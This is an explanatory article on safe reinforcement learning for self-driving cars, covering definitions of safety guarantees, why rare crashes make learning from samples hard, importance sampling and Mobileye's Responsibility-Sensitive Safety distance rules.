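# Safe reinforcement learning for autonomous driving: learning safety from samples or guaranteeing it with models

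## Reinforcement learning for driving and the meaning of a safety guarantee

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that scores the result, and shifts towards behaviour that scored well. This is attractive for driving because nobody has to write a rule for every traffic situation, but the program normally learns which actions are dangerous by taking them. In an older approach, control engineers start from a model, a mathematical description of how the car and other road users can move, and calculate in advance which manoeuvres are safe. These calculations hold only while traffic behaves as the model allows.

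### A car on a slip road

An automated car joining a motorway has to move into a gap in traffic before its slip road runs out. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) simulates this task, which has all the standard parts of a reinforcement learning problem. The *state* is what the car knows about its situation: for each nearby vehicle, whether the car can observe it, how far ahead and to the side it is, and its relative speed. The *action* is one of five choices (left, right, speed up, slow down, carry on), which a conventional controller turns into steering and acceleration. The *policy*, usually a neural network, maps states to actions and is the part that learning changes.

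After each action, the agent receives a *reward* and a *cost*. The reward measures good driving. Here it includes a fixed amount for completing the merge and a speed term, which is 0.1 when the car moves at close to the average speed of the traffic and −0.5 when it does not. The cost measures unsafe events. Li and colleagues assign a cost to collisions, unexpected decisions, and risky behaviour, such as heading for the end of the slip road with no way to merge or aiming for a lane that another vehicle already occupies. They keep the two signals separate because a policy that maximises a single weighted sum can offset a near miss with a quicker merge.

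One attempt at the merge, from start to finish, is an *episode*. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) describes a harder case, the double merge, where two streams of traffic cross over each other. The car makes ten decisions a second over 300 metres of approach and 100 metres of merging area. At 16 metres per second, an episode takes about 250 decisions, and the car may not learn whether an early decision was wise until the last one. *Exploration* means trying actions whose value is still uncertain, typically by choosing at random some of the time. A new policy starts from random settings, so the first episodes are close to pure exploration, and many of them yield *unsafe samples*, which are recorded experiences in which the car crashed or broke a safety limit.

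*Model-free* learning adjusts the policy from recorded experience alone, without predicting what traffic will do next. *Model-based* learning also uses or fits a function that predicts the next state, and can use those predictions for extra practice. Imitation needs no reward, since it fits the policy to what human drivers did in each state. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that people in the same situation choose differently and that small copying errors can accumulate. They used imitation to get a reasonable starting policy and reinforcement learning to improve it. The label "model-free" is a little misleading for cars when the experience comes from a simulator, because a model has produced all of it.

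### Four meanings of "safe"

Saying that the merging car is safe can mean at least four very different things. In the definitions below, $s_h$ and $a_h$ are the state and action at step $h$ of an episode that ends at step $H$, $c$ is the cost, and $F$ is the set of failure states, such as touching another vehicle or following it closer than some set distance. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) collects the formulas that learning researchers use, and the definitions of expected-cost, chance-constrained and almost-sure safety follow that survey.

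*Expected-cost safety* is the most popular in the learning literature:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=0}^{H}\gamma^h c(s_h,a_h)\Big]\le \xi$$

The total cost, averaged over many merges under policy $\pi$, stays below a limit $\xi$. Maximising expected reward under such a limit is a *constrained Markov decision process*. Li and colleagues set the limit between 0 and 0.1 according to traffic density and the user's appetite for risk. For example, a density of 0.57 and a risk level of 45% give a limit of 0.0595. A limit on the average still permits a collision in any particular merge if enough other merges go well. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number at or just below one, can weaken the limit further by giving later events less weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a crash at the last of 250 steps counts about 8% as much as one at the first, even though the merging happens at the end of the episode.

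*Chance-constrained safety* limits how often anything goes wrong at all:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big[s_h\in F \text{ for some } h\le H\big]\le \delta$$

With $\delta$ at one in a million, the chance constraint allows a failure in at most one merge in a million. The survey by Wachi and colleagues includes an inequality showing that the probability of any failure is never larger than the expected cost, here the expected number of failed steps, because every merge with a failure contains at least one failed step. A low enough limit on the undiscounted count therefore implies the chance constraint, but the chance constraint does not imply that limit. For example, suppose one policy follows too closely for ten steps in 1% of merges, and another does so for a single step in 10% of merges. Both average 0.1 unsafe steps per merge, but the chance of a violation is 1% for the first and 10% for the second.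 Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point in general form and extend their learning algorithm to handle both kinds of limit.

A safety probability also means something different if it applies to each time step rather than to a whole merge. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, define a probabilistic level of safety in which each constraint holds with a given probability at each time step. Even at 99.9% per step, about 22% of 250-step merges would contain at least one violation if violations at different steps were independent.

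*Almost-sure safety* removes the allowance:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big[c(s_h,a_h)\le \xi\big]=1 \quad\text{for every } h$$

With $\xi = 0$, the merging car incurs no cost in any state that it has a positive probability of reaching. The limit may also vary from step to step, as a speed limit does along a road. The probability depends on a distribution of traffic. If that distribution never includes a lorry shedding its load, a policy can be safe with probability one and still be unable to respond to such a lorry. The formula also covers only the steps up to $H$, so if an episode ends when the car enters the lane, the car can finish one metre in front of a faster vehicle without any violation.

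*Worst-case safety* drops probability altogether. Let $d_h$ stand for everything outside the car's control at step $h$, and $D$ for the disturbances that the model admits. The safe set is then

$$\Omega^*=\{s_0:\ \text{some policy keeps } s_h\notin F \text{ for all } h\ge 0 \text{ and all } d_0,d_1,\ldots\in D\}$$

This describes in words the "maximal robust safe set" in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026). A car that starts inside the set and only takes actions that keep it inside, whatever the disturbance, never fails. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) describes the usual way to compute such sets, by solving a game in which the controller maximises the distance to failure and an imaginary opponent minimises it.

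If the model allows the driver behind the gap to keep accelerating into the merging car, hardly any gap counts as safe, so a usable model has to assume that this driver reacts and brakes. If the model gives the driver up to one second to react, the merging car may take a gap only when it can avoid a collision for every reaction time up to that limit, even with the vehicle ahead braking as hard as the model permits. A driver who looks at a phone for two seconds is outside $D$, so the guarantee does not cover that merge. If real traffic stays inside $D$, worst-case safety rules out failure in every merge, which none of the other definitions does without relying on a distribution of traffic. The drawback is *conservatism*, the progress or comfort lost by forbidding actions that would have been safe. *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*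 (Krasowski, 2024) describes the extreme case, in which a loosely written specification may leave standing still as the only verifiable action at an urban junction.

The field's vocabulary does not distinguish these meanings. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles through Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization* (Wen, Duan and colleagues, 2020) bounds the expected risk of a driving policy and describes the bound as a hard constraint, but calls its algorithm only "approximately safe". *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) more sensibly classes limits on expectations as *soft* constraints, since they can still permit violations, especially early in training or in unfamiliar traffic.

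### Safe when, and safe where

Any of the four definitions can apply to the finished policy only, or to every policy the car uses during training as well. Wen and colleagues take safe reinforcement learning to cover both learning and deployment. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) is stricter and treats problems whose constraints must hold almost surely even during training. Most methods do not meet this standard. Krasowski observes that learning with soft constraints usually converges to a safer policy but is typically unsafe during training, especially in the first episodes.

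Even a proven guarantee for training can allow many collisions. Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their algorithm keeps violation of the limit small at every update, up to an error that depends on the quality of its estimates. (They acknowledge that their experiments, on a humanoid robot and a small drone, do not meet all the assumptions of the proof.) When the limit is a collision probability, the algorithm keeps that probability low for each successive policy. At a limit of 1% per episode, a training run of 100,000 episodes could still include about a thousand collisions.

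Collisions in a simulator use computing time but are arguably useful, since they show the policy what to avoid, whereas even one collision on a public road is unacceptable. That is why, as Krasowski notes, researchers mostly train and evaluate reinforcement learning systems for driving in simulation, although a simulator never fully reproduces the real world. Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, followed a common approach to learning a left turn at a junction without signs. They required the policy to stay within a limit on the probability of danger at every point in learning, trained each network on 20,000 simulated runs, and then tested the result on a real car in Mountain View, California. Their guarantee assumes that other drivers follow a predictable distribution and are not hostile.

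Li and colleagues, however, expect more training in real traffic, where exploration would have to be safe from the outset, because good simulators are hard to build and a policy can behave differently on the road than it did in simulation (the *sim-to-real gap*). The gap can be wide even in careful work. In the study by Yan and colleagues, the simulated car has no sensors for detecting other vehicles and reads their exact positions and speeds from the simulator, so we can't tell from a clean record in simulation what would happen if a radar missed a motorcycle.

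People often blur these distinctions when they argue about learned driving. The objection that a car must crash in order to learn is strong against exploration on public roads, but weak against a policy that crashed only in a simulator and no longer changes. A thousand simulated merges without a collision are evidence of a low failure probability in that simulator's traffic, but people sometimes present them as a worst-case guarantee.

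### Three positions

Brunke and colleagues write that control theory uses a given model to provide guarantees for known operating conditions, while reinforcement learning relies on data, which makes it adaptable but leaves it without formal guarantees.

Control theorists naturally favor deriving safety from a model, and Mobileye, the Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, takes the same position for the safety layer of its software. This approach is appealing because a proof covers situations that nobody has sampled. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also argue that serious accidents are too rare for a learner to estimate their probability well. People who hold this view accept some conservatism and the need to defend the model.

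Much of the machine learning community would rather learn safety from samples, often with algorithms that limit expected cost. The argument for this is that nobody has a complete model of how drivers negotiate with each other. In dense traffic, for example, the car behind may yield if a merging car shows its intention early enough. Yan and colleagues write that hand-made rules scale poorly and become brittle in complex traffic. Waiting for a provably safe gap can also be unsafe, because the car may reach the end of the slip road before it finds one.

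The remaining position combines the two, with a learned policy proposing actions and a model-based component constraining or checking them. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends a version with soft penalties during training and, in deployment, a hard *safety filter* that blocks or changes unsafe actions. *High-level Decisions from a Safe Maneuver Catalog with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies the combined approach to merging. The learned policy chooses among short manoeuvres that a planner has already constrained to be safe, so it is responsible only for comfort and speed. The paper reports no collisions in any of its simulated evaluations.

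These positions overlap more than the disputes suggest. Shashua co-founded Mobileye, and his 2016 paper with Shalev-Shwartz and Shammah combines a learned component with an unlearned planner. The learned component outputs "desires": a target speed, a position across the lanes, and a choice to give way, take way or keep clear for each other vehicle. The planner then finds the path that best fits those desires, subject to hard constraints. The disagreement is therefore more about which component provides the guarantee, and what that component assumes, than about whether to use learning. In the 2016 design, the planner forbids paths that come too close to the *predicted* path of any other vehicle. If another driver does something else, the cars can collide even when the plan satisfies the constraint at every step.

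## Why accidents are too rare and too costly to learn from on the road

A learner penalized only for crashing has to crash before it can learn anything about crashing. Nobody would accept that on a public road, and learning would also be very slow, since even a mediocre driver rarely crashes. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) notes that as a car becomes safer, it meets fewer dangerous events and so has less to learn from.

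In 2016, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expressed this difficulty as a short mathematical argument. Because of it, they put a planner that is not learned underneath the learned part of their merging car.

### How large the penalty has to be

Their example is a car learning to overtake. The *return*, meaning the total reward for one episode, lies between −1 and 1 if there is no accident. A smooth, completed overtake scores near 1, and staying stuck behind a slow vehicle scores near −1. An accident gives a return of $-r$, where the designer chooses $r$.

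If accidents happen in a fraction $p$ of episodes, a penalty of $r$ per accident lowers the average return by about $pr$. Maximising the average return therefore favours reckless driving whenever it gains more than $pr$. Suppose that cutting in aggressively completes more overtakes and raises the average return by 0.1, but causes one accident in a million episodes. With $r = 1{,}000$, those accidents lower the average by only 0.001, so the aggressive policy scores higher, and it continues to do so until $r$ reaches 100,000. In other examples the gain from recklessness could be as large as 2, the whole width of the ordinary range, so a penalty that reliably holds the accident probability to $p$ has to be much larger than $1/p$. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest $p = 10^{-9}$, so $r$ would have to be far above a billion.

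A penalty of that size makes the average return extremely hard to measure. The *variance* of the return, which describes how widely it scatters, equals the average of its square minus the square of its average. Accidents alone contribute $pr^2$ to the average square. The average return itself can be no further from zero than $pr + (1-p)$. Subtracting gives the paper's Lemma 3:

$$\mathrm{Var}[R]\ \ge\ pr^2-\big(pr+(1-p)\big)^2\ \approx\ pr^2$$

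The approximation holds when $p$ is tiny and $r$ is well above $1/p$. With $p = 10^{-9}$ and $r = 10^{10}$, the first term is $10^{11}$ and the second is about 121.

The typical error in an average over $n$ episodes is $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[R]/n}$. Since ordinary returns run from −1 to 1, a learner must estimate the average to within about 0.1 to tell a good policy from a slightly worse one. That takes $10^{11}/0.1^2 = 10^{13}$ episodes. Counting accidents gives the same number. Accidents lower the average by 10 here, so estimating that loss to within 0.1 means estimating the accident rate to within 1%. This takes about 10,000 accidents, the number expected in $10^{13}$ episodes. If each episode lasts 25 seconds, as in the double merge, one car would need about eight million years to drive them all.

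On average, a car drives $1/p$ episodes before its first accident, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat this as the minimum experience needed by any algorithm that optimises the average return. A billion 25-second episodes come to about 800 years of continuous driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars could complete them in under ten months, so a large company could reach the first accident but not the other 9,999, which no regulator would permit anyway.

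All of this only measures one fixed policy. To improve the policy, the learner has to estimate a gradient, the direction in which to change the network's weights, and estimate it again after every update. The usual remedy for noisy gradients, subtracting a *baseline* (a typical return) from each observed return, doesn't help much here because one return in a billion is still $-10^{10}$ whatever the baseline is. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that the baseline would also be hard to estimate, for the same reason.

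The difficulty would remain even without a huge $r$. Dividing every reward by $r$ would shrink the variance, but also the differences between policies. A constrained Markov decision process avoids the huge penalty, but the learner must still determine whether $p$ is below its limit, and measuring $p$ to within 10% takes about 100 accidents. The size of the penalty is also limited in practice. Isele and colleagues noted when training their left-turn policy that larger penalties produce larger gradients, which can harm learning.

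### Taking safety out of the learner

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that hard constraints belong outside the learning process. They split the policy into two functions applied one after the other:

$$\pi_\theta=\pi^{(T)}\circ\pi^{(D)}_\theta$$

Here $\pi^{(D)}_\theta$ is the learned part, which chooses the desires, and $\pi^{(T)}$ is the planner. In the experiments, the path has ten points, 0.1 seconds apart. The planner scores each candidate path by how far it departs from the desired speed and lane position, and by its timing relative to other vehicles. For example, if the learned part has chosen to give way to a vehicle, a path scores worse unless the car reaches the point where the two paths cross at least half a second after that vehicle. The hard constraints keep the car on the road and clear of other vehicles' predicted paths.

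If the planner prevents every accident, the return stays between −1 and 1, its variance is at most 1, and 100 episodes are enough to estimate the average to within 0.1. But the planner may not prevent every accident, because its path covers only one second and a car travelling at 16 metres per second needs about two seconds of hard braking to stop. A path can therefore be clear for its whole length and still end where no clear path exists. Mobileye's later safe-distance formulas, RSS, are meant to remove this weakness.

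The variance of the gradient also grows with the number of decisions in an episode, about 250 in the double merge. To reduce it, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues arranged the desires as an *options graph*, a sequence of small choices. The car decides whether to change lane, then whether to go, push in or stay, then whether to change its speed, and finally how to treat each nearby vehicle. Once the lane change is decided, the learner can evaluate how it treats the other vehicles over two or three seconds, or 20 to 30 decisions. The car needs to revisit the higher choices only about once a second. Both measures cut the effective number of decisions roughly tenfold.

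They tested the design on the double merge in a simulator. After starting with imitation, they divided the simulated cars into two groups and let one group learn while the other drove with a fixed policy, swapping the roles for ten rounds (an early use of self-play). They released videos but no collision counts or comparisons with other methods. Because the sensing, simulation and planning software and the human driving data were proprietary, they called the work "a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment". The paper's support for the split is therefore almost entirely mathematical.

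### Making danger less rare

Lemma 3 is correct, but the conclusion drawn from it assumes that accidents are the learner's only information about danger and that its episodes come from ordinary driving. A designer can change both conditions.

The simplest change is to penalise close calls as well as crashes. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) lists several measures that allow this second by second for each vehicle. *Time-to-collision* is how long two road users have before they collide if neither changes course or speed. *Post-encroachment time* is the delay between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. According to University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026), near misses are a thousand times more common than crashes in simulated testing. If that ratio held for the overtaking car, its first informative episode would come after about a million attempts instead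 of a billion. Isele and colleagues went further with the network they tested on a real car, training it to maximise its margin from other traffic, which could be measured on every run.

Near misses also contain information that crashes lack, since they show the car getting out of trouble. In an earlier draft (2022) of their paper, Liu and Feng argue that crash data alone may not work, because an accurate gradient needs examples of success in dangerous situations as well as failure. The Michigan researchers trained on both and reported a 90% improvement in a vehicle's safety performance at Mcity, the university's test track. The announcement does not define "safety performance", so it's hard to say how many accidents this would prevent. A more basic difficulty with using near misses as a substitute for accidents is that some accidents have no near miss before them. For example, a car that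 keeps generous gaps can still hit a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van.

Another option is to discard most of the ordinary driving data. Liu and Feng consider training data in which only a fraction $\rho$ is safety-critical and the rest contributes nothing to the gradient on average. Leaving out the rest does not bias the gradient estimate. If the size of the gradient is unrelated to whether the data are critical, it also cuts the variance by a factor of at least $1/\rho$, which is at least a millionfold when one example in a million is critical.

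Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained simulated attackers to crash into an automated car, giving a reward of 20 for a crash and nothing otherwise. Ordinary reinforcement learning was stuck from the start, but when they discarded the 99.3% of time steps that were not critical, the attackers learned to raise the crash rate. This is good evidence that rarity was the obstacle. However, an attacker has an easier task than the car because it can ignore uneventful traffic, from which the car has to learn how to make progress. Discarding data also only removes noise, and somebody still has to find the critical moments.

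Dangerous encounters are easy to find in a simulator, because an episode can begin in one. Suppose a merging car meets a hard-braking vehicle at close range once in a million merges, and crashes in one in a thousand of those encounters. The probability of a crash is then $10^{-9}$ per merge, but if every episode starts with the encounter, the first crash comes after about a thousand episodes. *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2018) automates the choice of conditions during training and reports policies that are robust to rare events that random sampling would probably miss. However, a car that always starts in a dangerous encounter learns how to escape it but not how to avoid it, for example by leaving a longer gap ten seconds earlier. The designer also loses track of how much each kind of danger matters, because a one-in-a-million encounter and a one-in-a-thousand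 encounter may appear equally often in training.

*Importance sampling* corrects that distortion. The designer draws episodes from an artificial distribution $q$, in which danger is common, and multiplies each return by the ratio of the episode's probability in ordinary traffic, $P$, to its probability under $q$:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[R(x)]=\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\,R(x)\right]$$

In the worked example, let $q$ raise the accident rate from one in a billion to one in a hundred. Each accident then gets a weight of $10^{-7}$ and enters the average as −1,000 instead of $-10^{10}$. The variance drops from $10^{11}$ to about $10^4$, and a million episodes do the work of $10^{13}$. (This assumes that all accidents get the same weight, which is close to the best case.)

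Feng and colleagues reduced the number of test episodes in this way. On a simulated two-lane motorway, an automated car crashed in $1.58\times10^{-7}$ of its 400-metre episodes in natural traffic, and in $3.21\times10^{-3}$ when trained attackers made hostile moves at selected moments. After reweighting to correct for the attacks, the second rate agreed with the first within the precision of the test. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took about 190 million episodes in natural traffic and 91,000 with the attackers. They were testing a finished car, but a learning algorithm can use the same correction. *FIRE* (2022) does this for computer networks by showing a learner more server failures than occur naturally and weighting its updates to compensate.

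The method has limits even in simulation. Liu and Feng warn that its variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Most tests of this type therefore cover short scenes with few road users, though Feng and colleagues simulated trips of 25 kilometres. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021) aims for the distribution that would reduce the variance to zero, but calculating that distribution exactly requires already knowing the accident probability.

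The weights are a deeper problem, because they depend on $P$, and $P$ comes from a model of traffic. If the model assigns an accident zero probability, no weight can correct for the omission. Crash records can sometimes be used to check the model. The simulator in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (2023) produced $1.25\times10^{-4}$ crashes per kilometre at one roundabout, where the real rate was $1.21\times10^{-4}$. That is an impressive match, but the check needed a place with enough recorded crashes, and no such record exists for events that happen once in a billion merges.

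On a real road, the designer can't choose $q$ because other drivers won't brake dangerously on request, so the 2016 argument still fully applies. In a simulator, the $1/p$ limit no longer applies, and the main concern becomes the simulator's accuracy.

### Slow learning in the tail

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua returned to the subject in two essays that Mobileye published on 27 May 2026. The mathematical one, *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, is about imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning. They argue that networks that copy human drivers improve so slowly as the data grow because of a combination of rare situations (the long "tail" of the distribution) and common situations that have more than one right answer.

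Their model is a small network with one hidden layer that learns to give each input one of two labels. Nine times out of ten, the input is a common type for which both labels are equally correct, like a junction where a driver could reasonably go or wait. Otherwise, it is one of many rare examples, each with a single correct label. The $i$-th most frequent rare example appears with probability $p_i$ proportional to $i^{-\beta}$, a *Zipf distribution*, and a smaller $\beta$ puts more probability in the tail.

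The network adjusts its weights after every example. Over $T$ examples, rare example $i$ appears about $p_iT$ times and pushes the relevant weight the same way each time. The common examples push that weight too, but at random, because their labels are arbitrary. Random pushes partly cancel, so their total grows only as the square root of $T$, and in a space of $d$ dimensions only a small part of each push falls on any one weight. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

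$$\frac{p_iT}{\sqrt{T/d}}=p_i\sqrt{Td}$$

For the network to learn the example, the ratio has to reach about 1, which requires $T\gtrsim 1/(d\,p_i^2)$. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $p_i$ at one in a million, the network needs about a billion training examples, and the rare one will appear about a thousand times among them. A situation ten times rarer needs a hundred times as much data.

Now let $\varepsilon$ be the total probability of the examples that the network has yet to learn. For a Zipf distribution, $\varepsilon$ is roughly proportional to $i^{1-\beta}$, where $i$ is the first unlearned example. Substituting this into the requirement on $T$ gives

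$$T\ \gtrsim\ \frac{1}{d\,\varepsilon^{2\beta/(\beta-1)}}$$

so the error falls no faster than $T^{-(\beta-1)/(2\beta)}$. When $\beta = 2$, halving the error takes 16 times the data. When $\beta = 1.25$, it takes about a thousand times.

The derivation usefully explains how ordinary data can drown out rare data, but it does not support everything Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conclude from it. They point out that $\beta = 1.25$ reproduces the slow improvement they attribute to language models, but they do not measure $\beta$ for driving. They also write of "fundamental information-theoretic limits". In their model, however, each rare example looks the same every time and has a fixed label, so a learner that simply stored what it saw would need to see each one only once. The squared probability comes from the training method, stochastic gradient descent, not from a shortage of information.

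The companion essay, *Driving The Long Tail* (2026), proposes a remedy. Its main example is a motorcyclist who has fallen and is lying in the road facing traffic. If a network fails every time it meets this situation, but the situation has probability $p$, the failure adds only about $p$ to the average error and training hardly corrects it. *Scenario boosting* replaces the average with a search for the worst scenario:

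$$\min_\theta\ \max_{s}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim G(s)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

Here $s$ is a scenario that someone could describe in words, $G(s)$ is a source of variations on it, and $\ell$ is the error of the network $f_\theta$ on input $x$ with correct answer $y$. Averaging within each scenario prevents one mislabelled image from dominating training.

Mobileye searches for training scenes with a program named Meteor, which uses a model that can interpret both images and text. For each failure, Meteor proposes a cause (for instance, that the network fails to detect people whose legs are hidden) and searches the company's recordings for similar scenes. If the network also does worse than average on those, Meteor adds them to the training data. When real footage runs out, the company generates video.

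The proposal is closer to the replies to the 2016 paper than to the paper itself. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua accept that finding rare events in data from large fleets and simulating such events both strengthen the learning signal. Many of their examples are perception failures, which a planner with hard constraints can't correct because it won't keep its distance from a motorcyclist that the cameras have missed.

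Mobileye has a commercial interest in arguing that more data alone will not be enough, because it sells a more structured system and competes with firms that rely on learning everything from data. On the day the essays were published, it also launched Meteor and a scenario generator, Genario, in *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), which refers readers to the essays for the scientific foundations. That interest does not make the mathematics wrong, but neither essay reports how far Meteor reduces failures. Mobileye also says that Meteor is not meant to find "black swans", combinations of conditions too unusual to recur, so any risk they carry remains.

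Other researchers have since found that targeted training can reduce simulated collisions, though it helps some planners much more than others. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), further training on generated dangerous scenes cut collisions from 28.0% to 12.2% of tests for SparseDrive, a network that plans a path from camera images, and from 37.5% to 19.2% for a second planner, DiffusionDrive. Ordinary driving got no worse. *CriticalScenes* (2026) found a similar drop for SparseDrive, from 52.7% to 28.2%, after also giving it more candidate paths to choose from. SparseDrive's different starting rates in the two papers show how much these percentages depend on the test. A third planner, UniAD, barely improved, from 66.7% to 65.2%, and its frontal and side collisions became slightly more common. Henry Liu, who directs Mcity, describes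 a "seesaw problem" in which training against one failure is followed by another that nobody anticipated.

Rarity is also a problem for methods that prove safety instead of learning it. Liu and Feng point out that it is hard to verify that the assumptions behind a formal guarantee hold in every rare event.

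## The case for fixed rules: safe distances that can be proved

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Mobileye published in 2017, reduces the assumptions about other road users to a few numbers, such as the hardest braking to expect from the car ahead. These numbers are enough to calculate how much room a car needs. An RSS distance leaves enough room to stop completely, whereas the planner in the 2016 merging car checked only one second ahead.

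### What a car can promise

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) starts with a car surrounded by traffic in the middle lane of a motorway. The car can't avoid a crash if a neighbouring car swerves into it, and the only way to rule this out is to stay parked. A car can still be guaranteed never to cause a crash and to allow for reasonable mistakes by others, even though it can't be guaranteed never to be hit.

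Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) takes its notion of "reasonable" from the duty of care in tort law, under which anyone whose actions could harm others must take reasonable care. RSS turns that duty into five rules. Drivers must not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly, or insist on right of way when another driver fails to give it. They must also be careful where the view is limited, and avoid a crash if they can do so without causing another.

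They prefer proof to testing mainly because, again, serious accidents are rare. Showing on the road that automated cars cause a thousandth as many deaths as human drivers would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would restart the count. They also reject simulation as a substitute, because a simulator might correctly predict one policy's crash rate but fail to show that another policy makes an odd move that confuses human drivers. A proof avoids these problems because it holds for every policy that obeys the rules, even one that changes every week.

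### The safe distance

The simplest rule covers two cars in one lane. The follower drives at speed $v_r$ and the leader at $v_f$. In the worst case, the leader suddenly brakes at $b_{\max}$, the hardest braking that the rule allows for, and stops after $v_f^2/2b_{\max}$ metres. The follower takes a reaction time $\rho$ to respond, and may be accelerating at up to $a$ when the leader brakes. It covers $v_r\rho+\tfrac12a\rho^2$ metres while reacting and reaches a speed of $v_r+a\rho$. It then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder, which takes at most $(v_r+a\rho)^2/2b_{\min}$ metres. The gap has to make up the difference:

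$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right]_+$$

The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 3 m/s², follower braking of 4 m/s² and leader braking of 8 m/s². The follower covers 15.4 metres while reacting and 124.0 metres while braking, and the leader needs 56.3 metres to stop. The safe distance is therefore about 83 metres, or 2.8 seconds of driving. It changes a great deal with the assumptions:

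| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 83 m |
| Follower does not accelerate while reacting | 71 m |
| Leader can brake at 10 m/s² | 94 m |
| Reaction time is 1 second | 111 m |
| Leader can stop instantly | 139 m |
| Follower always brakes at 8 m/s² | 21 m |

The proof holds for every row. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness. Assuming that the leader can brake harder is safer but slows traffic, and in the extreme case the follower has to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still.

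The formula improves on time-to-collision, which many emergency braking systems use to decide when to act. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018), in *Vision Zero*, give the example of a car at 10 m/s following another at 9.99 m/s. Because time-to-collision does not account for the possibility that the car in front will brake, a system that brakes when the cars are two seconds from colliding would do nothing until the gap had shrunk to two centimetres.

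### Danger, proper response and blame

A situation is *dangerous* when the gap is shorter than the safe distance. The *proper response* defines what each driver must then do. During the reaction time, the follower may do anything except accelerate at more than $a$. After that, it must brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until it has stopped or the gap is safe. If it stops, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe. The leader must not brake harder than $b_{\max}$. If the cars collide, the driver who broke these limits is to *blame*.

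The proof that a compliant follower never hits the leader is by induction, showing that safety at one moment carries over to a later one. The follower sets off only when the gap is safe. If the gap stays safe, there is no crash, because a gap has to become unsafe before it can reach zero. Otherwise, the gap at some moment shrinks to exactly $d_{\min}$, and the follower begins its proper response. $d_{\min}$ is defined to be long enough for the follower to stop behind the leader even if the leader brakes at $b_{\max}$ until it stops. The follower either regains a safe gap or stops without a collision and waits for one. It then drives freely from a safe gap again, and the same argument applies.

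The follower never has to predict what the leader will do. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the benefit as reducing a question about future safety to a condition that a car can check now. Heavy traffic adds little difficulty, because the car calculates an acceleration limit for each neighbour separately and obeys the strictest. This works only if the limits never conflict, so RSS does not require a leader to speed up when another car approaches fast from behind. The leader might have to brake for a third car at the same moment.

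RSS offers worst-case safety, but only for disturbances that count as reasonable. Its safe distance describes a safe set with a single formula, and barrier functions extend the idea to situations that need a more general description. If every road user complies with RSS, no one crashes, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call "utopia". Hasuo compares RSS to a contract in which each driver relies on the others to behave responsibly and must do the same. He considers a world without accidents unrealistic because human drivers will sometimes break the contract.

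### Lane changes, junctions and hidden traffic

Cars side by side are always too close lengthwise, so they need a safe sideways distance. In the worst case, both cars accelerate towards each other at the highest permitted sideways rate for the reaction time and then brake sideways. The distance is safe if this still leaves a small margin between them.

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous only when the lengthwise and sideways distances between two cars are both unsafe, and the proper response depends on which became unsafe last. Suppose a car moves into the lane ahead of another. If the lengthwise gap was safe when it moved across but later becomes too short, the car behind has to brake. If the gap was already too short, the car changing lanes has to stop moving across. If it carries on, it is to blame for what RSS defines as a reckless cut-in.

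At a junction or merge, two routes overlap and one usually has priority. A car on the other route is at a safe distance if it can react and stop before reaching the overlap. It may also go ahead of a car with priority if that car can react and brake in time. Without this permission, a car on a slip road could wait indefinitely in dense traffic. A driver with priority must still try to avoid a vehicle that is already in the way. For example, if a car has run a red light and is stuck in the junction, a driver with a green light must brake if there is enough room.

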